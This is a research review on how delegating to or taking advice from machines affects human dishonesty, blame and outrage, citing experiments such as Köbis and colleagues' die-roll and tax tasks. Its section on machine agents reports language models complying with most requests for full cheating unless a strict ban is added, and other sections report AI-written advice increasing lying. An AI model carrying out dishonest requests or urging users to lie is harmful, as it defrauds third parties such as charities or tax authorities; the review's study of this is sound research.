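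Taking advantage of a machine is different from using its decision against a third person. A borrower who exaggerates their income to a bank's loan chatbot takes advantage of the machine, while a lending officer who leaves the software's biased refusal in place to protect a bonus harms the applicant. Karpus and colleagues called the effect they found "algorithm exploitation", but their participants were in the borrower's position, because the machine had made no unethical decision that they could leave uncorrected. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting an institution is not the same as benefiting a particular person, and that they did not test what happens when a person bears the machine's losses.

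People felt less guilty about taking money from an AI than from a person. In the Jena experiment, where the victim was always a person, participants felt about as guilty with a computer partner as with a human one. The games and participants differed, but together the results suggest that guilt depends more on who gets hurt than on who helps cause the harm. If so, an overseer would not necessarily feel less guilty because a machine made the original decision.

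### What closes the cooperation gap

Researchers call people's lower willingness to cooperate with machines the *machine penalty*. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) measured it in groups of four, with nearly 2,000 participants in all. In each of 20 rounds, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they gave, so each player earned most by giving nothing, while the group earned most if everyone gave everything.

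All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Economists would usually object to this deception, but it ensured that the machines' style of play could not explain the results. People who believed they were playing with machines gave 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round than the other players (95% confidence interval). The gap remained when players could see what each partner gave, when they could pay to reward partners, and when they could pay to punish them. It disappeared only when players could both reward and punish, with an interval from 2.3 fewer tokens to 1.5 more.

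Makovi and colleagues did not predict this and offer only a tentative explanation. When players could reward but not punish, those who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing how little they could get away with. The threat of punishment seems to have stopped this, although players almost never punished anyone.

Another of their comparisons is closer to the overseer's position. In the basic version of the game, some players were told that only one or two of their three partners were machines. These players gave about as much as those in groups they believed were entirely human. Players in this version could not see who had given what, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain this. People may have stopped holding back because a person would now bear part of the cost. The researchers included these groups for exploration, so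 the evidence is only suggestive.

A machine's behaviour can also close the gap between how people treat machines and how they treat each other. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma with other people or with agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Players exchanged messages before each of ten rounds and met a new partner every time. Some agents always tried to help their partner, and some pursued only their own interest. Others, which the researchers called fair, balanced the two but slightly favoured themselves.

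Participants who knew they were facing a fair agent cooperated about as much as those facing a person. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the purely helpful agents than between humans, and almost a full standard deviation lower with the selfish ones. The fair agents occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, whereas the helpful ones kept theirs. Participants apparently took advantage of the helpful agents because their kindness was unconditional, as in the trust game.

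Participants also guessed how often others in their position cooperated, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They gave the highest estimates for people who faced fair agents. Across the experiment, these estimates predicted people's own cooperation better than any of their opinions about their partner. This gives some support to the idea that a machine's conduct can change what seems normal, which may be one reason people asked for more in the power-to-take game. But the link is only a correlation, and people who cooperate may assume that others do too.

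### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

How people behave also depends on what they expect others to think of them. If the public judges a machine's wrongs more leniently than a person's, an overseer may have less to fear from leaving one uncorrected. In the early 2020s, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues reported eight studies of such judgements in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In their main scenario, a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers because the first stage of screening rates women lower than men. Some participants read that a human personnel specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did.

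Among the 770 participants in the central study, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 out of 100 when a human was responsible and 61.1 when an algorithm was, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. An initial sample of 240 had shown no significant difference, so the researchers added participants, a practice that makes false positives more likely. However, they registered the addition in advance, and five replications covering race, age and gender discrimination also found less outrage at algorithms. The gaps ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest was in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

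People were less outraged mainly because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings. On a scale of 0 to 100, they put the human's prejudiced motivation at 74.7 and the algorithm's at 59.4, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In a later study, Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly. Their outrage was 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human (5.85). When the company was known for treating women well, outrage was only 4.96.

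The gap doesn't seem to be caused by ignorance of the technology. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, it was 0.34 standard deviations, and it was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. People who know that a model learns from past data may find it harder to see its output as an expression of dislike.

People were not consistently less angry at a company when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated. In one study, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a firm that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human. After they heard of it, their outrage averaged 64.5 for the firm with the algorithm and 60.2 for the firm with the human, but the difference was not significant. In another study, people who judged two discriminating firms side by side were slightly less negative about the one with the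 algorithm (54.4 against 59.7). People were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

These participants judged the discrimination or the firm, not a person who noticed the algorithm's bias and approved its ratings anyway. An outrage score of 61 is still high, and if an overseer knowingly let the bias stand, people would have a human motive to be angry about.

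### When the decision favours the person judging it

Participants in most of Bigman's studies had no personal stake in the outcome, but those in *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) did. In its six experiments, with 2,794 participants, either an AI system or a human manager made a decision about the participant, usually in an imagined workplace. In one scenario, the AI or manager settled a dispute between the participant and a colleague over a bonus.

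When the decision went against them, people rated the AI as fairer than the human, by 0.72 and 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments. They saw the AI as unemotional and therefore less likely to hold something against them. A reminder that AI can be biased reduced the AI's advantage in these ratings. When the decision went in their favour, the ratings of the AI and the human did not differ significantly.

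Winning led people to rate both deciders as fairer, but the effect was larger for the human. In the dispute over the bonus, people rated the manager 2.35 points higher when they won than when they lost, and the AI 1.51 points higher. So a good result influences people's sense of fairness whether the decider is a human or an AI. But a favourable decision is not necessarily biased, and the winners in these scenarios had no reason to think that the colleague had lost unfairly.

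Utz (2024) tested bias more directly in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*. Participants imagined applying to a bank for a large loan and saw how often its algorithm granted loans to people who couldn't repay them. In the first experiment, with 594 participants, one version of the algorithm made this mistake for 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, so it was more lenient towards men. In another version, the rates were almost equal. Utz expected men to see less wrong with the algorithm that favoured them than women would.

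Men rated the algorithm that favoured them about as discriminatory as women did (5.20 against 5.06 out of 7). But women rated the unbiased version as more discriminatory than men did (5.00 against 4.49), perhaps because women expect such systems to disadvantage them. A second experiment with 399 participants and a larger difference in error rates produced a similar pattern.

People who recognised the bias did not always object to the algorithm. Ratings of how acceptable it was for the algorithm to decide on loans did not differ significantly between the biased and unbiased versions in either full sample. Utz suggests that men may have shown a subtle self-serving bias, because they marked down the algorithm that favoured them less than their fairness ratings implied. That explanation is doubtful, since women did not mark it down much either. Confusion is a better explanation, because fewer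 than half of those who saw the pro-male version in the first experiment correctly identified which group it favoured. In the second experiment, men who understood the bias did find the algorithm less acceptable when it favoured men (3.29, compared with 3.93 for the unbiased version).

The study therefore provides little evidence that people excuse an algorithm's bias because it helps them. But the men had little to gain, since the loan was imaginary and the bias at most improved their chance of approval. Some may also have doubted that a loan they couldn't repay was an advantage. A lending officer with a real bonus at stake has a stronger reason to ignore the bias.

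### Who takes the blame in a team

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people give the human a larger share of the responsibility for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI. In four studies with 1,801 participants, the scenario described a team of two that processed bank loans. An investigation later found the team responsible for a mistake such as discriminatory lending, but the scenario didn't specify which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers put more of it on the human in question.

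In the first study, participants imagined being on the team and gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. In another, participants judged someone else's team and gave the person on it about 65 points with an AI teammate and between 51 and 54 with a human one. The shift was similar in size for falsified financial information and for a harmless-sounding filing error. Across the studies, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

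Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy, or freedom to act differently, and this statistically explained part of the shift. A loan officer can question or refuse an instruction, while people tend to assume software works within limits others have set.

The result is hard to interpret because, on this scale, any responsibility not assigned to the AI automatically goes to the human. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked about each party on a separate scale. Their participants held the computer about 15 points less responsible than a human partner but did not hold themselves any more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to disappear instead of moving to the person. The two studies also differ in that the deciders in Jena knew exactly what they had chosen, whereas the bank employees did not know who had made the mistake.

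The findings on outrage and blame are compatible. Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with a human who did the same job, so participants who read about the algorithm had no individual colleague to blame. Nyilasy and colleagues included a person alongside the AI. A person who oversees an AI may therefore attract blame that no individual would otherwise have received. This could make overseers more careful, but only if they expect the blame. None of these experiments tested whether expecting blame stops people from keeping a profitable error.

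### Which effects are specific to machines

The machine penalty is specific to machines, because the same people would have treated a human partner better in the same games. Fair behaviour by the machine, or a combination of rewards and punishments, can remove it. Two other reactions are also specific to machines: people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does, and when a human and a machine fail together, they assign more of the responsibility to the human, at least on a scale that divides it between the two.

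People feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine, but sharing it with a human has much the same effect. People also see a decision that favours them as fair whether a person or a machine makes it. These effects may be the main influence on an overseer who gains from a machine's decision against someone else. Chen's 2.8-cent difference is the only result here in which a machine made people less generous to another person than human company did, and it is too small and uncertain to explain a marked rise in greed. Until a study compares how people respond to the same greedy request from a machine and from a human, it is safer to assume that the overseers in the power-to-take game were responding to an opportunity that a human partner could also have given them.

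## When do people let a machine do a profitable wrong for them?

In the power-to-take game, the person stepped in after the machine had made a claim on a stranger's money. People who delegate a task are involved earlier, because they tell the machine what to do. For example, a bank manager might tell lending software to keep defaults as low as possible. The manager never has to write a rule against applicants from a minority district, but the software may apply one anyway, and the bank profits.

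Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on what people ask a machine to do when cheating pays (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*). They tested dishonesty, rather than discrimination or taking from another participant, in people recruited online in the United States.

### Four ways to instruct a machine

In the main task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Someone who saw a 2 could report a 2 and earn 2 cents, or report a 6 and earn 6 cents. The rolls added up to 35 for everyone, so honest reports paid 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. The researchers paid any extra money and knew the true rolls. People tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private.

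In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a simple program. Some told the program which number to report for each face of the die, so to cheat they had to enter an explicit rule like "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, of which one was honest, one had some inflated numbers and one had only sixes. A third group set a broad goal by turning a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

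In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as they would for a chatbot. The table shows how many were honest under each arrangement.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| A program, with explicit rules | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
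| A program, with training data | Choosing the honest examples | About 50% |
| A program, with a broad goal | Turning the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% |
| A human or a chatbot, with written instructions | Wanting every report to match the roll | About 75% |

The last figure is based on what the people who wrote the instructions said they wanted the agent to report. Independent readers judged the same instructions more harshly and classified about 60% as honest.

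In a second study, 801 people could choose to report the rolls themselves or delegate. About half delegated, whichever type of instruction was available to them, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vaguer. Those who chose to delegate cheated about as often as those who had no choice, so there is little sign that dishonest people sought out the machine. Cheating seems to have depended more on how people could instruct it.

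The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have counted as honest if everyone had turned it at random. Someone who moved it one step from accuracy towards profit gained about 4 cents and counted as a partial cheat. But people did not choose at random. In a later experiment with the same dial, 31% chose maximum profit and only 11% chose maximum accuracy. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared how much people inflated their reports.

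### What vagueness changes

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a wish to earn more and can leave the method to the program. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares this to asking someone to minimise a tax bill and then looking the other way.

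Written instructions allow the same vagueness, and some participants used it. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, one person told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Another, in a tax task, told it outright that taxes were theft and that it should report no income. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who did not take part in the research, told the magazine that lying hurts people's self-image, and that only nudging someone else to lie may hurt it less.

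Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people had to write explicit rules, which left no doubt about what the program would do, so vagueness does not explain everything. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. Perhaps it is easier to lie when a machine delivers the lie, or easier to write one dishonest set of rules than to type a false number again and again while looking at the true one.

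The ways of instructing the machine differed in more than vagueness. Writing six rules takes more thought than turning a dial, and only the dial came with the word "profit". *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) kept the dial and separately tested the effects of a preview and of different labels. Half of the 788 participants could preview what the program would report at each setting. Among both those with a preview and those without, half saw the ends of the dial labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

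The preview did not make people more honest, although it should have if people cheat through a vague instruction because they don't know what the machine will do. The average setting, on a scale from 1 (full honesty) to 7 (full cheating), was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, which was not a significant difference. People did use the preview. Those who had it tried about seven or eight settings before committing to one, compared with about three without it, and they predicted the program's reports more accurately.

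The labels had a much larger effect. The average setting fell from 4.80 with neutral labels to 3.56 with moral ones. The share of people who chose complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%. The share who chose the most cheating, which earned them a few extra pence, fell from 31% to 20% when that setting was called "maximize cheating".

People seem to have found it useful to be uncertain about whether their choice counted as wrong. They could see exactly how the program would inflate the numbers and still think of it as maximising profit. With the neutral labels, people rated a high setting as more permissible and felt more honest about their choice, even though they cheated more. These ratings would also make sense if some participants sincerely thought they were allowed to use a setting called "maximize profit", since the researchers had offered it in a paid experiment. In that case, the new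 label may have corrected a misunderstanding, or simply shown that the researchers disapproved.

Either way, knowing what a system would do was not enough to keep people honest. If the bank manager saw a forecast of refusals by district under the heading "expected default savings", they would know what the software would do and might still find it easy to approve.

### People asked humans to cheat too

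To test whether people are more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person, Köbis and colleagues had each of their 390 writers instruct both a human agent and a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how much cheating the writers wanted from the two. Independent readers, who did not know which kind of agent each text was for, saw no difference either. The large differences between the rows of the table do not show that people are more willing to ask a machine.

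The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $2 would keep $1.30 if they declared all of it and the full $2 if they declared nothing.

On average, the 695 participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. This gap was statistically significant but small, and independent readers again found no clear difference between the instructions. Köbis and colleagues note that even two percentage points of undeclared income would add up to a large sum across a country, but they state that people do not necessarily request more unethical behaviour from machines than from humans.

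Every participant instructed both kinds of agent within a few minutes, so some may have kept their instructions consistent, which would hide part of any difference. The results still agree with Kirchkamp and Strobel's finding in Jena that people were no more selfish with a computer partner than with a human one.

One supplementary experiment points the other way. Participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls, instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Choosing an agent by its record is even less explicit than turning a dial, because nobody has to ask for anything. A firm does something similar when it buys the pricing software that has earned the most for other firms without asking how it did so.

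After trying all the arrangements, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax study said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. Most of the cheats said this too, though the preference was strongest among honest people. Köbis and colleagues conclude that systems should always let people do a task themselves, and perhaps make this the default.

### Machines carried out requests that people refused

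Humans and machines differed most clearly in how they responded to the instructions. For the die-roll task, 975 new participants acted as human agents. They could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the instruction writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Even so, about half refused when the instructions called for full cheating. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents fully complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests.

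The machine agents, four large language models, complied with about 95% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The researchers suspect the models were more cautious about taxes because tax cheating is a more familiar wrong. The gap between humans and machines remained when each kind of agent received instructions meant for the other, so differences in wording do not explain it.

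At these rates, if 20 people asked an agent to cheat as much as possible, human agents would carry out between 5 and 8 of the requests. The models would carry out about 12 in the tax task and 19 in the die-roll task. Dishonesty would therefore increase even if people asked machines only for things they would ask of a person. A clerk who is told to falsify a figure may refuse, which protects others before any overseer sees the case. Replacing the clerk with a model may remove that protection.

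Köbis and colleagues tried to discourage dishonesty by adding a message to the model's instructions. A general message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A more specific message stated that inaccurate reporting is a form of dishonesty. The strictest message was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or at the end of the user's request.

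| Model | Followed full-cheating requests with no added message (die-roll task) | Response to the added messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | Mostly refused with any of the messages, in either place |
| GPT-4o | 98% | Mostly refused only with the strict ban at the end of the request |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | Mostly refused only with the strict ban at the end of the request |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | Mostly refused only with the strict ban at the end of the request |

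In the tax task, the strict ban at the end of the request again worked best. The milder messages also led to mostly honest reports when they came at the end of the request, except with Llama. The specific reminder had no significant effect in the system prompt.

The best safeguard, a sentence forbidding the specific kind of cheating, is hard to use in practice. A person who wants a model to cheat will not add one, and a company that added one automatically would need a different sentence for every kind of task. The results also come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which their makers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Compliance rates may be quite different today, though newer models are not automatically more honest, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain. A machine that refuses a dishonest request is correcting its user, and experiments on this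 kind of correction need to test more than warning messages.

### Handing over a hard choice

People may also delegate when they don't stand to gain money. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, *European Economic Review*, January 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would give vitamin A supplements to seven children. When the choice had real consequences, the researchers carried it out for about one participant in ten.

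Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose choice the researchers would copy. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

| Group | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, mostly students, real donations | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second experiment, representative German and US samples | 27.8% | 18.3% |
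| Second experiment, real donations only | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donations only | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Delegating did not affect participants' own pay, and neither donation was wrong. Delegating spared them a difficult decision and knowing how it turned out. People who found the decision very difficult delegated much more often than those who found it very easy (41.0% compared with 16.8% in the second experiment). The study shows how people might justify leaving a moral decision to a machine, but not that they use one to profit at someone else's expense.

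In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision. Those who delegated to a person rarely gave that reason (4%) and were more likely to say that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Yet Hüholt and Szech had told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. They had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated ordinary human choices.

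To test whether people's belief in the AI's ability was partly an excuse, Hüholt and Szech looked at how participants in the second experiment rated AI's ability to make such decisions. An honest opinion shouldn't depend on whether the person's own decision is real. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Ratings were therefore higher for real donations only among participants for whom a good opinion of AI could help justify avoiding the decision.

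People who already trusted AI would naturally delegate to it more often, so Hüholt and Szech compared everyone in each group, whether or not they delegated. Because the groups were assigned at random, earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the result. People became less sceptical of AI when scepticism was inconvenient, but the effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale.

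People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI than to a person. Delegating may have caused this feeling, or the feeling may have made them more willing to delegate.

An overseer is supposed to judge how far to trust a machine. But a lending officer who would rather not decide a painful case, or who would earn a bonus by accepting the software's refusal, has a reason to overrate the software. Apparent deference could then begin as something closer to an excuse. The donation experiments support this only for the wish to avoid a painful decision, since no one in them stood to earn a bonus.

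### Is it moral wiggle room?

Köbis and colleagues, like Hüholt and Szech, appeal to moral wiggle room. The idea comes from the same 2007 paper in which Dana, Weber and Kuang measured selfishness in pairs. In another of their games, a dictator could see their own payment under two options but had to click a button to see the other person's.

Suppose one option pays the dictator $6 and the other pays $5. The recipient might get $1 from the first and $5 from the second, or the other way round, with equal chances. The dictator can click to find out which, and may learn that the extra dollar comes at the recipient's expense. A dictator who doesn't click can take the $6 and believe that they would have been generous had they known. In experiments with this game, people are consistently less generous when they can avoid the information. In a later review of many such studies, the drop in generous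 choices was about 16 percentage points.

But people who stay uninformed for any reason will usually take the $6. Without the information, the $5 option costs them a dollar and is no more likely to help. So someone who is bored or dislikes difficult choices will look just as selfish as someone protecting their self-image.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, separated these motives with data that they collected from 878 people in 2022. Each participant made several decisions, and in some of them could leave a payment hidden. In one version, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities and had to weigh a fair split against a larger total. In the last, also between two charities, one option was simply better once all the payments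 were visible.

| What the decision involved | Left the payment hidden | Effect of the option to hide on choices |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own money against a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points more selfish choices |
| Two charities, fairness against a larger total | 20.4% | 12.5 points more choices of the larger total |
| Two charities, one option plainly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points more choices of the worse option |

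People avoided the information almost as often when they had no money at stake as when they did, and the difference was not significant. A wish to profit without feeling selfish cannot explain why they left information hidden when choosing between two charities. Discomfort with difficult trade-offs may explain some of this avoidance. People avoided information less often when there was no trade-off, and those who still avoided it were probably not paying much attention.

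People may have had different motives in different decisions even though the averages were similar, so tho Pesch and colleagues looked at what each person did across the decisions. Of those who hid the payment when their own money was at stake, about 41% did so only in that version. Some of these people were selfish even when they could see everything, so they needed no excuse. Moral wiggle room would lead people to hide the payment only when they could profit, and to turn from generous to selfish once they could avoid knowing. Only about 21% of those who hid the payment did both.

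The estimate is approximate because the researchers inferred motives from choices. The versions also differed in other ways, and some people hid the payment only when choosing between fairness and a larger total. These people tended to be especially generous and may have wanted to leave a hard choice to chance.

Their result fits the donation experiments well. Many people there delegated a decision in which they had no financial interest, and did so more often when they found it hard. Moral wiggle room, in the narrow sense of a cover for profit, is not needed to explain this, but it is a better explanation for the die-roll task. Inattention might explain why people left a dial near the middle, but it is unlikely to explain why they chose less cheating once the label named it. People in that task could also gain a few cents by lying, and they had no difficult choice between two good causes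 to avoid.

An overseer might leave a file unopened to protect a bonus, to avoid an upsetting case, or out of inattention. If the bank stopped paying its lending officers a bonus for low default rates, it would remove only the first of these reasons, so a good deal of the avoidance may remain.

### How others respond to delegation

Moral wiggle room appeals partly because other people may accept the excuse. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment in which people tended to judge someone more leniently for a bad outcome if the task had been delegated to a machine rather than to a human. The people who could delegate did not take advantage of this, but the paper warns that others might, especially once they realise how observers react. The warning matters for organisations because they have more time than laboratory participants to learn what the public will forgive.

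In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) examined how people treat a partner who lets a language model decide. In their main experiment, 2,905 participants played five games about fairness, trust and cooperation. ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair, but that player still received the money. In some groups ChatGPT took over at random, while in others players chose whether to delegate to it.

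Players were about as generous when they knew their partner had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as when ChatGPT had taken over by chance. They scored 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others), and the difference was not significant. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that delegation does not crowd out prosocial behaviour. But this finding is about the partners of people who delegated, and does not show that those who delegate remain as considerate as they would have been if they had decided for themselves.

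Players treated a partner worse when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions than when the partner made them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, 49% cooperated when they faced ChatGPT's decision, compared with 56% for a person's. Karpus and colleagues had left open whether people would still take advantage of a machine if a particular person bore its losses. In these games a person bore them, and players still cooperated less.

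When players did not know whether ChatGPT or their partner was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person. People who could delegate did so slightly more often when their partner would not find out (41% of decisions) than when their partner would (38%). They also thought hidden delegation was a little more appropriate than open delegation, perhaps because they expected delegating openly to count against them.

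## Does unethical advice from a machine change what people do?

When a machine only gives advice, people are free to ignore it, and they have to do anything unethical themselves instead of delegating it to a program. For example, if a bank's software suggested that a lending officer enter a lower income for an applicant to make a refusal look justified, the officer would still have to type the false figure.

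### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such advice works by having 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result online. Each point reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a 6, though the researchers paid only one participant in ten. They could not see the rolls, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in a group lied.

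The researchers had first asked 367 other people to write the advice. Some writers would earn £3 if a reader then reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a 6. They then trained GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, on these texts and had it write its own advice. After screening out unclear texts, they used 20 honest and 20 dishonest ones from each source.

One group of participants read no advice and reported 3.98 on average, so people lied a little without encouragement. The others each read one text. Some knew whether a person or an AI had written it, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance of either. The table shows the average report in each group.

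| Advice | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI, for honesty | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Human, for honesty | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| AI, for dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Human, for dishonesty | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Advice to lie increased lying equally whether it came from an AI or a person, while advice to be honest made no significant difference. Dishonest AI advice more than doubled the amount of lying. Reports were 0.48 points above the honest average without advice and 1.09 points above it with dishonest AI advice. Leib and colleagues describe this as a 15% rise in reports, which makes the effect sound smaller than it was. The share of people who reported a 6 rose from 21% to 32%, when an honest group would report about 17%.

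The writers of the dishonest advice earned their bonus only for a 6, which might have made their texts unusually pushy. Leib and colleagues therefore repeated the test with advice from writers who would earn the same amount as their reader. The results were similar, although the effect of AI advice fell just short of significance when readers weren't told its source (p = 0.066).

The team had found the same pattern with an older model, GPT-2, in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, 1,572 people played a version of the game in which two players earned money only if they reported the same number. The player who reported first received the advice. The average report was 4.22 both without advice and with honest AI advice, but 4.99 with dishonest AI advice. Players in that game could justify a high report as a way to help their partner,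 but the 2023 experiment shows that advice to lie works even without this excuse.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, recalculated the main results of the 2023 experiment from the original data and confirmed them. An error in the original analysis is therefore unlikely, but they did not test new participants or a newer model.

### Why honest advice did so little

Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie gives people a justification for lying when they are tempted by the money but want to feel honest. Advice to be honest only repeats what they already know, and following it costs them money.

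Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who knew the source of their advice rated inflating a report as more justifiable after dishonest advice (41) than after honest advice (28), and as more common (76 compared with 67). But they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have lied first and then decided that lying was justifiable.

Another explanation for the asymmetry is that honest advice had less room to change reports. Without advice, reports were only about half a point too high, so honest advice could not lower them by much more than that, while dishonest advice could raise them by up to two points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of honest AI advice includes a reduction of 0.28 points, which would have removed more than half of the lying, so the experiment can't rule out that honest advice helped somewhat. It does show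 that dishonest advice had a larger effect than honest advice in this setting.

### Friendship against duty

The right answer in a die-roll task is obvious, but Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, used harder choices in three online experiments in March 2021. Some participants imagined being a recruiter who had to choose between a friend and a stranger who seemed better suited to the job. Others imagined being a prosecutor who could raid a friend's firm or a stranger's, or a health official with one place to fill on a kidney waiting list. All of them received $1.25, whatever they chose.

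An advisor told participants that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. They then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (friend) to 100 (stranger), and the researchers counted anyone below 50 as favouring the friend. The results cover the 1,593 people who answered a comprehension question correctly.

| Advisor | Effect of the advice, in points | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
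|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial people | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 (not significant) | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |

People ignored advice from a convicted criminal but followed advice from an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals, about as much as they followed advice from an impartial person. Knowing something about how an algorithm worked made little difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust machines too readily. They doubt that an overly trusting human in the loop can control a machine's decisions.

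The researchers ran the convict and algorithm versions one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, which weakens the comparison. About 63% of those advised by the convict were men, compared with 40% of those advised by the algorithm. Adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes hardly changed the result, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Participants may also have had reasons to treat the two advisors differently. An algorithm that draws on many people's judgments could seem more balanced than a single criminal, and somebody had apparently built it to give ethical advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that, at least for the algorithm with an unknown basis, people found it convenient to assume that the advice was sound because the choice was uncomfortable.

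The three experiments show that people who received opposite advice chose differently. Because none of the experiments had a group without advice, they cannot show which advice changed people's choices. Permission to favour a friend might have influenced people more than a warning against it, as in the die-roll task, or the warning might have influenced them more.

### ChatGPT on sacrificing a life

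The advice in those experiments was a single line the researchers wrote. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl used real answers from ChatGPT. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers gave arguments for the sacrifice and others against it.

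A week later, participants read one of these answers and judged one of two trolley dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, in one case by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Half the versions of the experiment named ChatGPT as the source of the answer, and the rest attributed the same text to "a moral advisor".

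The advice influenced judgments of both versions, and in the bridge version it changed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants said they would have reached the same judgment without advice, and only 67% thought the others would have done so.

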